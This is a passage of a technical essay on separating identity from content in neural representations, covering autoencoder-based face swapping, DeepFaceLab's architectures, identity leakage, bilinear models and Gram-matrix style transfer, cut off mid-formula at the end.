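# What shared latent representations reveal about separating identity from content in neural networks

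## What separating identity from content can mean

In face swapping, style transfer and voice conversion, a neural network replaces one aspect of an image or recording and keeps the rest. A face swap gives the person in a video another person's face but keeps the original expression and head tilt. Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Voice conversion turns a sentence in one speaker's voice into the same sentence in another's. In all three tasks, *identity* is what the network replaces (the person, the style or the speaker), and *content* is what it is supposed to keep, such as the expression, the layout of the picture or the words.

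Separating identity from content can mean at least three things, and a network can do one of them without doing the others. The obvious explanation for a good swap is that the network has separated the two factors internally, so that one can change without the other. This may well be right in many cases. Researchers who study language models assume something similar when they add a vector to a model's internal activity to change the tone of its answers.

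### Codes, decoders and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. Such a list is a *latent representation*, or *code*, of the input. Many swapping systems build on the *autoencoder*, in which an *encoder* $E$ maps an input $x$ (say, the pixel values of an image) to a code $z = E(x)$, and a *decoder* $D$ maps the code back to an image. Training adjusts both parts to lower the *reconstruction loss*, which measures how much the output differs from the input. A common choice is the average of $\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$ over the training images.

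This loss rewards accurate copies but doesn't constrain what any entry of $z$ represents. If the code is as long as the input, the encoder and decoder could simply pass the pixels through. Designers therefore often add a *bottleneck*, a code too small to hold everything in the input. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) expresses the hope that compression will often force the encoder to extract the main factors that vary in the data. Gabbay and Hoshen (2019) are more doubtful in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*. A single real number can in principle hold unlimited information in its digits, so a small code without added noise may discard less than its size suggests, even if the decoder can extract only some of that information.

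A code with $K$ entries is a point in a $K$-dimensional vector space. A *direction* is a line through that space along which some feature varies, for example from a closed mouth to an open one. A *subspace* is the set of points reachable by combining several directions, such as the plane spanned by two directions. Neither has to line up with individual entries of the code, so moving along the mouth direction could change a hundred entries at once.

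To find out what a code contains, researchers commonly train a *probe*, a classifier that takes the code as input and predicts some property, such as the speaker. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that this kind of classifier can use, but the decoder may not use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't use. Suppose speaker A's codes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and speaker B's are (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates A's points from B's, so a linear probe fails, even though the square of the first coordinate is always 1 for A and 0 for B.

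### Output, information, geometry

Separating factors of variation is usually called *disentanglement*, which means representing them in different parts of a code so that one can change without the others. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) made this a central aim of the field, arguing that an AI must learn to "identify and disentangle the underlying explanatory factors" in raw sensory data. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) said the term still had no generally agreed definition.

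One thing people mean is *separation in output*. Write $s$ for identity and $c$ for content, and suppose that some process $f$ makes an image $x = f(s, c)$ out of the two. An encoder with an identity part $E_s$ and a content part $E_c$ then separates them in output if mixing the parts of two images gives the right third image:

$$D\big(E_s(f(s_1, c_1)),\; E_c(f(s_2, c_2))\big) = f(s_1, c_2).$$

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, call this property data disentangling and distinguish it from feature disentangling, which is a property of the codes themselves. The equation describes a perfect swap but doesn't restrict what else the codes contain.

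*Separation in information* requires that the content code carry no information about identity, whatever method is used to read it. Gabbay and Hoshen write this as $I(c; e) = 0$, where $c$ is the content code, $e$ is the identity code, and $I$ is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) therefore also uses a weaker quantity, which measures how much information a specified class of models, such as linear ones, can extract. Probing experiments estimate this weaker kind of quantity.

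In *separation in geometry*, identity and content occupy different directions or subspaces of one vector space, so that each is easy to read out. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) defines disentangling in roughly this way. A simple transformation of the code, such as a linear one, should predict each factor, ideally using only a few of the code's elements. The paper also warns against confusing disentangling with invariance. An encoder can make a content code invariant to identity by discarding information about identity, whereas a disentangled code keeps both factors and discards as little information as is practical.

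Separation in the geometric sense comes in grades. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish networks in which two functions use different neurons, networks in which the functions fall into separate subspaces after the axes are rotated, and networks in which separating the functions requires a more general invertible linear map. They tested each grade by deleting one part at a time and checking that each deletion harmed one function and spared the other. In a recurrent network with tanh units that had learned several cognitive tasks, their score for this pattern was 0.00 when they deleted neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. Looking only at individual neurons can therefore miss the separation between functions.

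Other papers divide the concept differently. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) uses modularity (each part of the code predicts at most one factor), compactness (at most one part predicts each factor) and explicitness (a simple transformation recovers the factor). *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) argues that modularity and explicitness should define disentanglement, but it uses explicitness to mean only that the factors can be recovered. Neither paper's set of properties includes a separate one for whether a swap succeeds.

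### Two speakers and two sounds

A small example makes the differences concrete. Two speakers, A and B, each make two sounds, "ah" and "ee", and a network could store the four cases in either of these ways:

| Sound | Additive code, A | Additive code, B | Rotational code, A | Rotational code, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ah" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "ee" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

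In the additive code, the first two coordinates give the sound and the third identifies the speaker. Converting A to B means changing the third coordinate from 0 to 1, which is the same as adding the vector (0, 0, 1). The first two coordinates are identical for both speakers, so this code separates identity from content in the informational and geometric senses. Any decoder that uses all three coordinates properly will also give perfect swaps.

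The rotational code has no speaker coordinate. B's points are A's points after a quarter turn, which the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

carries out. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so conversion by rotation is exact for both sounds.

The method that worked for the additive code fails here. A's mean is (0.5, 0.5) and B's is (−0.5, 0.5), so the difference between them is (−1, 0). Adding it to A's "ah" gives (0, 0), but B's "ah" is (0, 1). Adding it to A's "ee" gives (−1, 1), but B's "ee" is (−1, 0). Each result is at distance 1 from both of B's real sounds, so it is no closer to the right one than to the wrong one. The average of the two results is still exactly B's average, so this conversion would pass a test that compared only averages.

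The rotational code is also ambiguous, whatever vector we choose. The point (0, 1) is "ee" if A is speaking and "ah" if B is, so we can't identify the vowel without knowing the speaker. Real speech networks seem to work partly this way. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) achieved high-quality voice conversion just by rotating a network's speech features.

(The rotation here depends on the speaker. Saha and colleagues look for one change of axes that holds for every input, and in the two-number code above no such change would help, because two different cases sit on the same point.)

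### Where the three senses come apart

The rotational code produces exact swaps without having a speaker direction, so correct output does not imply a particular geometry. Correct output also does not show what information a code contains. If the additive code is paired with a decoder that uses only the first two coordinates and a separate instruction about whose voice to produce, the swaps are perfect even though the third coordinate still identifies the original speaker. Something similar happens in trained systems. Gabbay and Hoshen examined the Multi-Level VAE, which they rated the best of the earlier transfer methods that did not use adversarial training, and found that its content codes still contained class information, which for faces means the person's identity. Information about one factor in a code meant for another is called *leakage*.

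The opposite failure can occur when two speakers, A and B, have four sounds each. A's sounds lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each of B's lies a quarter turn further on than A's corresponding sound. If both speakers use all four equally often, the point carries no information about who spoke. With the speaker's name as a third coordinate, a decoder can reconstruct everything. But changing the name from A to B while keeping the point (1, 0) turns A's first sound into B's fourth, so the swap changes the word even though the content code is free of identity. Separation in geometry fails as well, because no subspace that leaves out the speaker's name is enough to determine the sound. Someone who knew about the quarter turn could still convert correctly by rotating the point as well as changing the name, so separation in output always depends on which operation counts as the swap.

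Szabó and colleagues proved that training can produce a code that is statistically independent of an object's type but has a different meaning for each type. In their example, two types of car are photographed equally often from every angle. The encoder records the viewing angle for one type and the mirrored angle for the other. Each value is equally common for both types, so the code is independent of car type, and a decoder that also receives the type can undo the mirroring and reconstruct every image perfectly. But an angle transferred from one type to the other comes out reversed. They call this the reference ambiguity and show that labels recording only which images share a car type cannot rule it out, even with unlimited data, provided that at least two viewpoints are equally probable.

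In experiments with rendered cars, the ambiguity did not appear when the background was white. It did appear with photographic backgrounds, though most viewpoint transfers were still correct. The proof shows that success is not guaranteed, but the experiments suggest that networks often succeed anyway, for reasons the proof does not cover. Working out which further assumptions would guarantee success is a problem of *identifiability*, meaning whether the data and assumptions together determine the factors.

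A representation can have a separate direction for identity that has no effect on the output. Suppose the additive code stored the speaker in both a third and a fourth coordinate, and the decoder used only the fourth. The third would be a clean speaker direction at right angles to the sounds, and a probe on it would be right every time, but changing it would not change the voice. Szabó and colleagues describe a related failure in trained autoencoders, the shortcut problem, in which the encoder puts a full description of the image into the viewpoint part and the decoder ignores the part meant for the car. When they trained only for reconstruction, their transfers got worse as they enlarged the viewpoint code from 2 numbers to 16 and then 128. Adding an adversarial loss, in which a second network tries to tell real image pairs from swapped ones, removed the problem at all three sizes.

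The duplicated speaker also shows why a separate identity direction does not establish that the information is separate. Deleting the third coordinate removes a speaker direction, but the fourth still encodes the speaker. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) gives measures that detect this. For a candidate speaker subspace, retention measures how well a probe can identify speakers inside it, and leakage measures how well a probe can identify them outside it. Purity measures how badly a probe identifies speech sounds inside the subspace, and interference measures how much removing the subspace damages information about those sounds.

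They applied these measures to HuBERT, a widely used speech network. The best of their five methods found speaker subspaces well disentangled from speech sounds, with high purity and low interference, but all five left considerable speaker information outside the subspace. For this result, they estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers and tested them on 40 others. When they used the same speakers for both steps, the strongest method left no more than chance-level speaker information outside the subspace. The subspace seems to have fitted the particular voices in the sample, so any claim to have found the speaker subspace needs to be tested on new speakers.

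### Tenenbaum and Freeman's bilinear model

The rotational code is a special case of a model that predates all of these networks. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, wanted to explain how a perceptual system could recognise familiar words in an unfamiliar accent, or familiar letters in a new font. They represented an observation $y$ in style $s$ with content $c$ as

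$$y^{sc} = A^s b^c,$$

where $b^c$ is a vector that depends only on the content and $A^s$ is a matrix that depends only on the style. In the example above, "ah" and "ee" have the content vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), speaker A's matrix leaves them alone, and speaker B's matrix is $R$.

A bilinear model multiplies the factors, whereas an additive model sums a separate contribution from each, so in a bilinear model the style can change what a given piece of content looks like. The model is linear in either factor when the other is fixed, which makes it easy to fit. It also includes additive codes, because if every content vector ends with a constant 1, the last column of $A^s$ becomes a vector that the style adds.

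Their first test used 11 English vowels from 15 speakers, eight for training and seven for testing. Vowels from a new speaker pose the same problem as the point (0, 1), because one needs the speaker's matrix to recognise the vowel and the vowel to estimate the matrix. The algorithm guessed the vowels, fitted a matrix to the guesses, revised the guesses, and repeated. It classified 75.8% of the vowels correctly when it knew which recordings came from the same new speaker, and 69.8% when it had to work that out as well. Chance is about 9%, and the best method that made no adjustment for the speaker reached 61.7%, so modelling the speaker helped to identify the content, at least for these data.

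When style multiplies content, a new style is a whole matrix to estimate, whereas an additive style would need only a single vector. This made it hard to complete a font. The model learned 62 characters in five fonts and then had to draw the capitals A to I in a sixth, Monaco, from that font's other characters. A free style matrix had 173,280 numbers to estimate and produced shapes that did not look like letters. Restricting the new style to a mixture of the five known ones left only five numbers to estimate, and the letters were legible but lacked Monaco's distinctive look. A compromise between the two looked about right, though this could be judged only by eye.

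Even a perfect fit does not determine the axes of the content space, because for any invertible matrix $M$, the pair $A^s M$ and $M^{-1} b^c$ gives the same observations as $A^s$ and $b^c$. Interpreting a single coordinate of $b^c$ therefore requires some further argument.

### The task decides what identity is

Tenenbaum and Freeman use "style" and "content" for any two independent factors. In their classification and font tasks, style is the factor that takes new values at test time. When both factors take new values, they call the labels arbitrary. They fitted their model to the same face photographs twice, once with head pose as style and the person as content, and once with the labels swapped. It worked both times.

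Later work also lets researchers choose what counts as identity. Gabbay and Hoshen define it through the class labels in the training data. The class code should hold whatever all images with the same label share, and content is what stays unchanged when an image is moved to another class. In a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is the person, so expression is part of the content. For another collection of faces, they used expression as the label, so the person became part of the content.

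Higgins and colleagues also define disentanglement relative to a chosen division into factors. They divide up transformations of the world that change one thing and leave others alone, such as moving an object or changing its colour. A code is disentangled with respect to a division if it splits into independent subspaces that each respond to only one group of transformations. A code with one subspace for colour and one for position is disentangled if the division is into colour and position, but entangled if the division treats horizontal and vertical position as separate factors. Some lists of factors can't serve as a division. Rotations in three dimensions don't break up into three independent parts, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the reverse order. By this definition, a network that represents every possible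 turn of a head has to keep them all in one subspace, even though nodding, shaking and tilting may seem like three separate factors.

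## Face swapping with one encoder and two decoders

The first deepfakes came from an autoencoder whose compressed representation had no part set aside for identity. The script appeared online in autumn 2017 without an academic paper, so most published accounts are second-hand. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear one. The network took face images of 64 × 64 pixels (12,288 numbers, with three colour values per pixel), compressed each to 1,024 numbers, and rebuilt an image of the original size.

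It learned from pictures of two people, A and B. One encoder $E$ served both, but each person had a separate decoder, $D_A$ or $D_B$. Training minimised the sum of two reconstruction losses,

$$L = \frac{1}{|X_A|}\sum_{x \in X_A} \lVert x - D_A(E(x)) \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|X_B|}\sum_{x \in X_B} \lVert x - D_B(E(x)) \rVert^2,$$

where $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the two collections of pictures. To replace B's face in a video with A's, the system encodes B's face and gives the code to A's decoder, which produces $D_A(E(x_B))$. As Afchar and colleagues explain the intuition, the encoder should capture lighting, position and expression, while each decoder supplies the constant shapes and details of one person's face.

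Alan Zucconi's *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes* explains that two separately trained autoencoders would not work for face swapping, because each would base its code on different features and neither decoder could use the other's codes. Sharing the encoder is meant to solve this, but training doesn't test whether it does, because the loss does not include the swapped output $D_A(E(x_B))$.

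*High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects* (Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues, 2020) extended the design to one encoder with a decoder for each of several people. Training minimised only the reconstruction loss for the person in each picture, with no term for swaps, but the swaps were still convincing at megapixel resolution. Training on more than two people also made the expressions more faithful.

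### Identity in the decoder's weights

In this design, A's appearance is stored in the weights of $D_A$. A swap passes the same code to a different decoder, so it doesn't need an identity direction in the latent space and doesn't use one if it exists.

Storing a person in weights takes a lot of computation. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) made most of their face-swapped videos with this kind of autoencoder because most public deepfakes used it too. Each pair of people needed its own model, which took about a day to train on one graphics processor. Covering every pair in one group of 857 people would have required over 360,000 models and almost 1,000 processor-years, so they trained only 6,683 models. Naruniec and colleagues' version needs less computation because one model covers every pair in its training set, but each new person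 still needs a new decoder.

### Does a working swap show that the code is free of identity?

A's decoder turns B's codes into pictures of A with B's expression. None of B's identity shows in these pictures, but that doesn't necessarily mean the codes are free of it.

Face swaps preserve gaze only roughly. Wilson, Shic and Jain (2023), in *Introducing Explicit Gaze Constraints to Face Swapping*, measured gaze in swaps between 12 pairs of faces and found it off by 5.98° on average, though their gaze estimator has errors of around 4°. The eyes take up only about 5.6% of the face, so a loss averaged over the whole face gives them little weight. Adding a loss term for gaze reduced the error to 4.71°. Whether a feature counts as content therefore depends partly on how many pixels it affects.

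A bigger problem is the assumption that B's identity would show in the swapped face if the code contained it. Suppose the code is a pair $(e, s)$, where $e$ describes the expression and averages zero over each person's pictures, and $s$ is 0 for every picture of A and 1 for every picture of B. Each decoder computes the brightness of one pixel as $ae + ws + b$, and all three weights start at zero.

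Decoder A only receives $s = 0$ in training, so $w$ has no effect on its loss and stays at zero. The decoder therefore draws B's expressions on A's face perfectly, even though the code identifies whose picture it came from. Decoder B only receives $s = 1$, so training determines only the sum $w + b$. If the correct sum is 10, gradient descent sets each weight to 5, because it adjusts the two by equal amounts here. When decoder B receives one of A's codes, with $s = 0$, the pixel comes out 5 units too dark, so the swap is bad in this direction.

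A decoder trained only on person A sometimes produces a face that resembles person B, whose face was the input. Afchar and colleagues report that enlarging the code improves fine detail but makes the output resemble the input face, because information about the face's shape reaches the decoder. Traces of B in the output show that the code carries some information about B's appearance, but the absence of traces is much weaker evidence that it carries none.

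### An encoder that keeps the two people apart

An encoder could send A's faces to one region of the latent space and B's to another, far away. Each decoder would learn only its own region, and both could still reconstruct perfectly. In a swap, A's decoder would receive a code from B's region, which it was never trained on, so its output could be anything.

The training loss cannot rule this out. Take a system that swaps well, and let $T$ be any invertible map of the latent space. Apply $T$ to A's codes only, and have A's decoder undo it:

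$$E'(x) = \begin{cases} T(E(x)) & \text{if } x \text{ shows A} \\ E(x) & \text{if } x \text{ shows B} \end{cases} \qquad D'_A(z) = D_A(T^{-1}(z)).$$

The reconstructions and the loss stay the same, but the swap becomes $D_A(T^{-1}(E(x_B)))$. If $T$ moves A's codes far away, $T^{-1}$ moves B's codes just as far in the opposite direction, out of the range where $D_A$ works. If $T$ instead reshuffles the codes within one region, the swap can produce a realistic image of A with the wrong expression, like the mirrored angles in Szabó and colleagues' car example. The construction only requires an encoder flexible enough to tell A from B and encode them differently.

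Something close to this happens in practice. Royer, Bousmalis and colleagues (2017), in *XGAN*, trained a pair of autoencoders with partly shared layers to turn photographs of faces into cartoons and back. Their loss included an alignment term that penalised the encoders when a classifier could tell photograph codes from cartoon codes. When they gave this term too little weight, the two sets of codes were easy to tell apart and the translations did not look realistic. (The paper's appendix attributes what looks like the same failure to too *much* weight, which is probably a slip, since the classifier there reached perfect accuracy.)

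### The shared-latent-space assumption

A swap needs the encoder to give corresponding pictures of A and B the same code. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, made this an explicit assumption of their system, UNIT, which translates between two kinds of image, such as sunny and rainy streets, without having matched pairs to learn from. They assume that for any corresponding images $x_1$ and $x_2$ there is a code $z$ with

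$$z = E_1(x_1) = E_2(x_2), \qquad x_1 = G_1(z), \qquad x_2 = G_2(z),$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are encoders and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are decoders. Translation is then $G_2(E_1(x_1))$, which is the same exchange of decoders as in a face swap. Naruniec and colleagues name this work as a strong influence on theirs.

Liu and colleagues needed an assumption because unpaired images don't determine which image corresponds to which. Infinitely many ways of pairing sunny streets with rainy ones are consistent with the same two collections. Their assumption implies that translating an image to the other collection's style and back returns the original, but getting the original back doesn't imply that the assumption holds. In the thought experiment above, the round trip might work even if the image in the middle were nonsense.

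The assumption also requires the shared code to determine everything about an image of either kind. But a sunny street could correspond to many rainy ones, with more or less rain. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) therefore assumes that only a content code is shared, and adds a style code specific to each kind of image.

A perfectly shared latent space can still carry information about identity. Suppose 80% of A's pictures and 20% of B's show a smile, and a smile has the same code for both people. With equal numbers of pictures, guessing "A" for every smile and "B" for everything else will be right 80% of the time. The code therefore predicts who is in the picture, even though it contains nothing about either person's features and the swaps can be perfect.

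### What brings the codes together

If separate regions would satisfy the loss, why do ordinary deepfakes work?

Part of the answer is probably that A and B go through the same encoder weights. Similar pictures therefore tend to get similar codes unless training pushes them apart, and the reconstruction loss does little to encourage that. This fits Dolhansky and colleagues' experience that people who looked alike tended to give better swaps. But Liu and colleagues say that weight sharing alone doesn't guarantee equal codes for corresponding images, and that even equal codes may mean different things in the two domains. *Semantically Robust Unsupervised Image Translation for Paired Remote Sensing Images* (2025) makes the same point about satellite images.

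UNIT therefore adds other constraints. A second network scores how real the translated images look, and a further loss term penalises the model if translating an image to the other domain and back doesn't reproduce the original. To measure what the constraints contribute, Liu and colleagues translated satellite photographs into maps and counted the pixels whose colour was close to the true map's. Accuracy was 0.568 with weight sharing but no round-trip term, 0.569 with the round-trip term but no weight sharing, and 0.600 with both, so neither was indispensable and using both helped a little. All three versions kept the network that scores realism, which the original deepfake autoencoder lacked.

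A small code also helps separate identity from expression. A's decoder already holds A's constant features, so repeating them in the code wastes space that could describe the expression. Limited space therefore discourages a detailed description of the face, as Afchar and colleagues' remark about larger codes suggests. It does little to keep the code from including a label for the person, since one bit can distinguish two people.

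Distorted training pictures add another pressure. The encoder receives a warped face, and the decoder has to produce the unwarped original. *swap face*, an online guide to the algorithm, credits the original implementers with the explanation that the swap works because the encoder and A's decoder treat B's face as a warped picture of A and "reconstruct" it into A. Naruniec and colleagues compare similar training in another face-swapping system to denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore damaged inputs.

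This explanation doesn't require the code to be free of identity information. The encoder could preserve B's wider jaw, and the swap would look just as good if A's decoder could correct the jaw as it corrects any other distortion.

Explicit alignment is the most direct remedy when the two collections occupy separate regions of the latent space. When Royer and colleagues trained with only the reconstruction and alignment terms, the classifier's accuracy settled at around 50%, which is chance, and swapping decoders produced reasonable but low-quality translations. Skin tone and gender mostly carried over. But matching two distributions can do harm if the collections differ in content. Bright red hair was over-represented in the cartoons, and it appeared very often in the cartoons the system generated. Few of the photographed people wore glasses, and glasses disappeared when the system translated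 cartoons into photographs. Royer and colleagues attribute most of the system's mistakes to such differences.

### DeepFaceLab's two structures

In *DeepFaceLab*, Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe an open-source program that they call the dominant deepfake framework of its time. It offers two network structures, DF and LIAE. DF is the design described so far plus a shared network between the encoder and the two decoders. Petrov and colleagues found that DF could swap faces but did not carry over enough from the video, such as its lighting, and added LIAE to fix this.

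LIAE has one encoder and one decoder for both people, with two intermediate networks in between. InterAB processes the faces of both A and B. InterB processes only those of B, the person in the video. The decoder receives a code made of two halves:

| Picture to produce | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A, in training | InterAB's output for A | the same again |
| B, in training | InterAB's output for B | InterB's output for B |
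| A with B's expression (the swap) | InterAB's output for B | the same again |

Because one decoder draws both people, the code, not the choice of decoder, now has to determine which person is drawn. Wilson and colleagues interpret the first half of the code as attributes, such as expression, and the second as identity. In training, the second half comes from InterAB only when the face is A's, so a second half from InterAB becomes "hardwired" to A's face. A simpler reading also fits these facts, in which the decoder draws A whenever the two halves are equal.

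LIAE has an advantage over DF in a swap because its decoder was trained on InterAB's codes for B in the first half of its input, whereas DF's decoder for A never received a code from any picture of B during training. But LIAE's loss doesn't prevent the decoder from ignoring that half of the input for B, which could happen if InterB's half described B's face completely. The network would then reconstruct both faces perfectly, but the swap would lose B's expression.

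Petrov and colleagues say that InterB's output is meant to shift the code toward the desired person. This shift may not be an identity direction in the sense of the additive code, which would require roughly the same shift for every frame. A swap in LIAE replaces InterB's output for a frame with InterAB's output for that frame, and the difference between them may vary across frames because nothing in the design keeps it constant.

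The comparison of structures used 100 frames sampled from each of 500 videos. It also included deeper versions, marked HD, trained with an adversarial loss (GAN), with and without TrueFace, an option that pushes A's and B's codes towards each other. The identity, landmark and pose columns are distances, so lower is better, while higher is better for structural similarity.

| Structure | Structural similarity | Identity | Landmarks | Pose |
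|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.36 | 1.12 ± 1.07 |
| LIAE | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.32 | 0.91 ± 0.86 |
| DFHD, GAN | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.40 | 1.33 ± 1.21 |
| DFHD, GAN and TrueFace | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.35 | 0.99 ± 1.02 |
| LIAEHD, GAN | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.34 | 1.00 ± 0.97 |
| LIAEHD, GAN and TrueFace | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.33 | 0.83 ± 0.81 |

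LIAE does better than DF on every measure, but the ranges overlap heavily, especially for pose. TrueFace improves expression and pose in both structures and leaves the identity score unchanged. This is consistent with the idea that bringing the codes together mainly helps A's decoder decode B's expressions, but the ranges are so wide that this is only weak evidence.

Petrov and colleagues also report, judging by eye, that LIAE matches the face shape in the video better than DF, which they count as an improvement. The closer match helps the new face fit the head, but face shape is also part of what makes B look like B, so some of LIAE's advantage may come from keeping more of B's identity. The identity score can't show whether it does, because face-recognition scores are not very sensitive to face shape, as Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) point out in *MYSTIQUE*.

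### What replaced them

Both structures now belong to an earlier generation. In their survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the field from autoencoders through adversarially trained generators to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Most later systems can insert any person's face without training a model for each pair of people, usually by giving a general decoder a description of that person. *VFace* (2026) extends diffusion-based swapping from images to video without retraining.

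A general decoder can draw anybody, including the person it is supposed to replace, so identity left in its inputs is more likely to show in the output. *DFREC* (2024) found that swapped faces were nearly as similar to the replaced person as to the new one, and used this to try to recover both faces. Cheng and colleagues, who built the recent diffusion model MYSTIQUE, attribute such leakage to training, which still consists largely of reconstructing a picture of one person. A model can therefore lower its loss by copying identity from the inputs meant to supply expression, lighting and background. This explanation also fits the old autoencoder.

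They measured how closely the output's jawline followed the replaced person's, using rendered characters whose true face shape was known. A score of 0 meant the output did not follow it at all, and 1 meant the output copied it. Six earlier methods scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and two diffusion-based ones scored 0.60 and 0.52.

MYSTIQUE itself scored 0.34, and its training uses a later version of the old warping trick. In a version without the lighting input, hiding random blocks of the picture instead of a face-shaped area lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.54. Randomly changing the face shape in the input that supplies the expression lowered it further, to 0.38, and also replacing the person in that input with an invented one lowered it to 0.33. Adding the lighting input, which also shows the replaced person's face, raised the score to 0.60. Cheng and colleagues got it back to 0.34 only by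 first warping that face to the new person's shape.

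## Style transfer and style as feature statistics

Neural style transfer began with an explicit formula for style, whereas the face-swapping autoencoder captures identity only by training a separate decoder on each person's pictures. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used VGG, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs, and kept its weights fixed. Their method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until VGG's responses to the image match its responses to a photograph in one respect and to a painting in another.

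### Two losses on one network

VGG is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. The responses of one filter across all positions form a *feature map*, or channel. For a layer with $N$ filters and $M$ positions, let $F_{ik}$ be filter $i$'s response to the new image at position $k$, and $P_{ik}$ its response to the photograph there. The content loss compares the two position by position:

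$$L_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}(F_{ik} - P_{ik})^2.$$

Gatys and colleagues used a fairly deep layer to represent content. When they rebuilt images from single layers, the early layers reproduced almost every pixel, while the deeper ones kept the objects and their arrangement but lost fine detail.

For style they used the *Gram matrix*, which multiplies the responses of each pair of filters and sums over positions:

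$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}(G_{ij} - A_{ij})^2,$$

where $A$ is the painting's Gram matrix. The style loss averages $E$ over five layers, from shallow to deep. The total loss weights style 1,000 or 10,000 times as heavily as content.

Suppose one filter responds to blue and another to curved strokes, and the picture has four positions in a row. If the left half is blue with curved strokes, the responses and their Gram matrix might be

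$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = FF^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 8 and the 2 measure how strongly each filter responds overall, and the 4 measures how much the two filters respond in the same places. Moving the blue strokes to the second and fourth positions changes the rows of $F$ to (0, 2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0, 1), but $G$ stays the same. If the strokes move to the right half and the blue stays on the left, the 4 becomes 0. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where. Some local layout survives because a filter in a deep layer covers a large patch and can respond to a whole swirl.

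The paper's "key finding" is that the network's representations of content and style are separable. This means that content from one image can be combined with style from another, though Gatys and colleagues say that usually no image matches both targets exactly. The content representation still contains information about style. A layer's Gram matrix can be calculated from its feature maps, so the content representation of a photograph includes the photograph's own style at that layer. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on raw responses of this kind to tell which period a painting came from.

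### Matching distributions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, gave the Gram matrix a statistical interpretation. They treat the vector $f_k$ of all $N$ responses at each position as one sample, so an image becomes an unordered set of $M$ points. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a standard way to compare two such sets, maps every point to a new vector $\phi(f)$ and measures the distance between the averages of the mapped vectors in each set. The map determines a *kernel*, $k(x, y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$.

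If $\phi(f)$ lists the entries of the matrix $ff^\top$, the kernel is $k(x, y) = (x \cdot y)^2$. The average of $\phi$ over a picture is then its Gram matrix divided by $M$, so

$$E = \frac{1}{4N^2}\,\text{MMD}^2.$$

Minimising the style loss therefore pulls the new image's cloud of responses towards the painting's.

Two images can have the same Gram matrix but different distributions of filter responses. For example, responses of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a sum of squares of 4, though their means are 1 and 0.5. The survey *Neural Style Transfer* (2017) attributes much of the method's instability to such coincidences. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) adds that reversing the sign of every response also leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

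Li and colleagues then tried other statistics. One version matched only the average response of each filter, a second used a Gaussian kernel, and a third matched each filter's mean and standard deviation. Judged by eye, all gave reasonable pictures, though they looked different. In the deeper layers, matching averages produced thick strokes and the squared kernel produced finer texture. So the Gram matrix is one of several statistics that can be used to represent style, and the choice affects what the style looks like.

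### Adaptive instance normalisation

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, used the mean and standard deviation. Their operation, AdaIN, takes a channel $x$ from the photograph and the same channel $y$ from the painting, and computes

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y),$$

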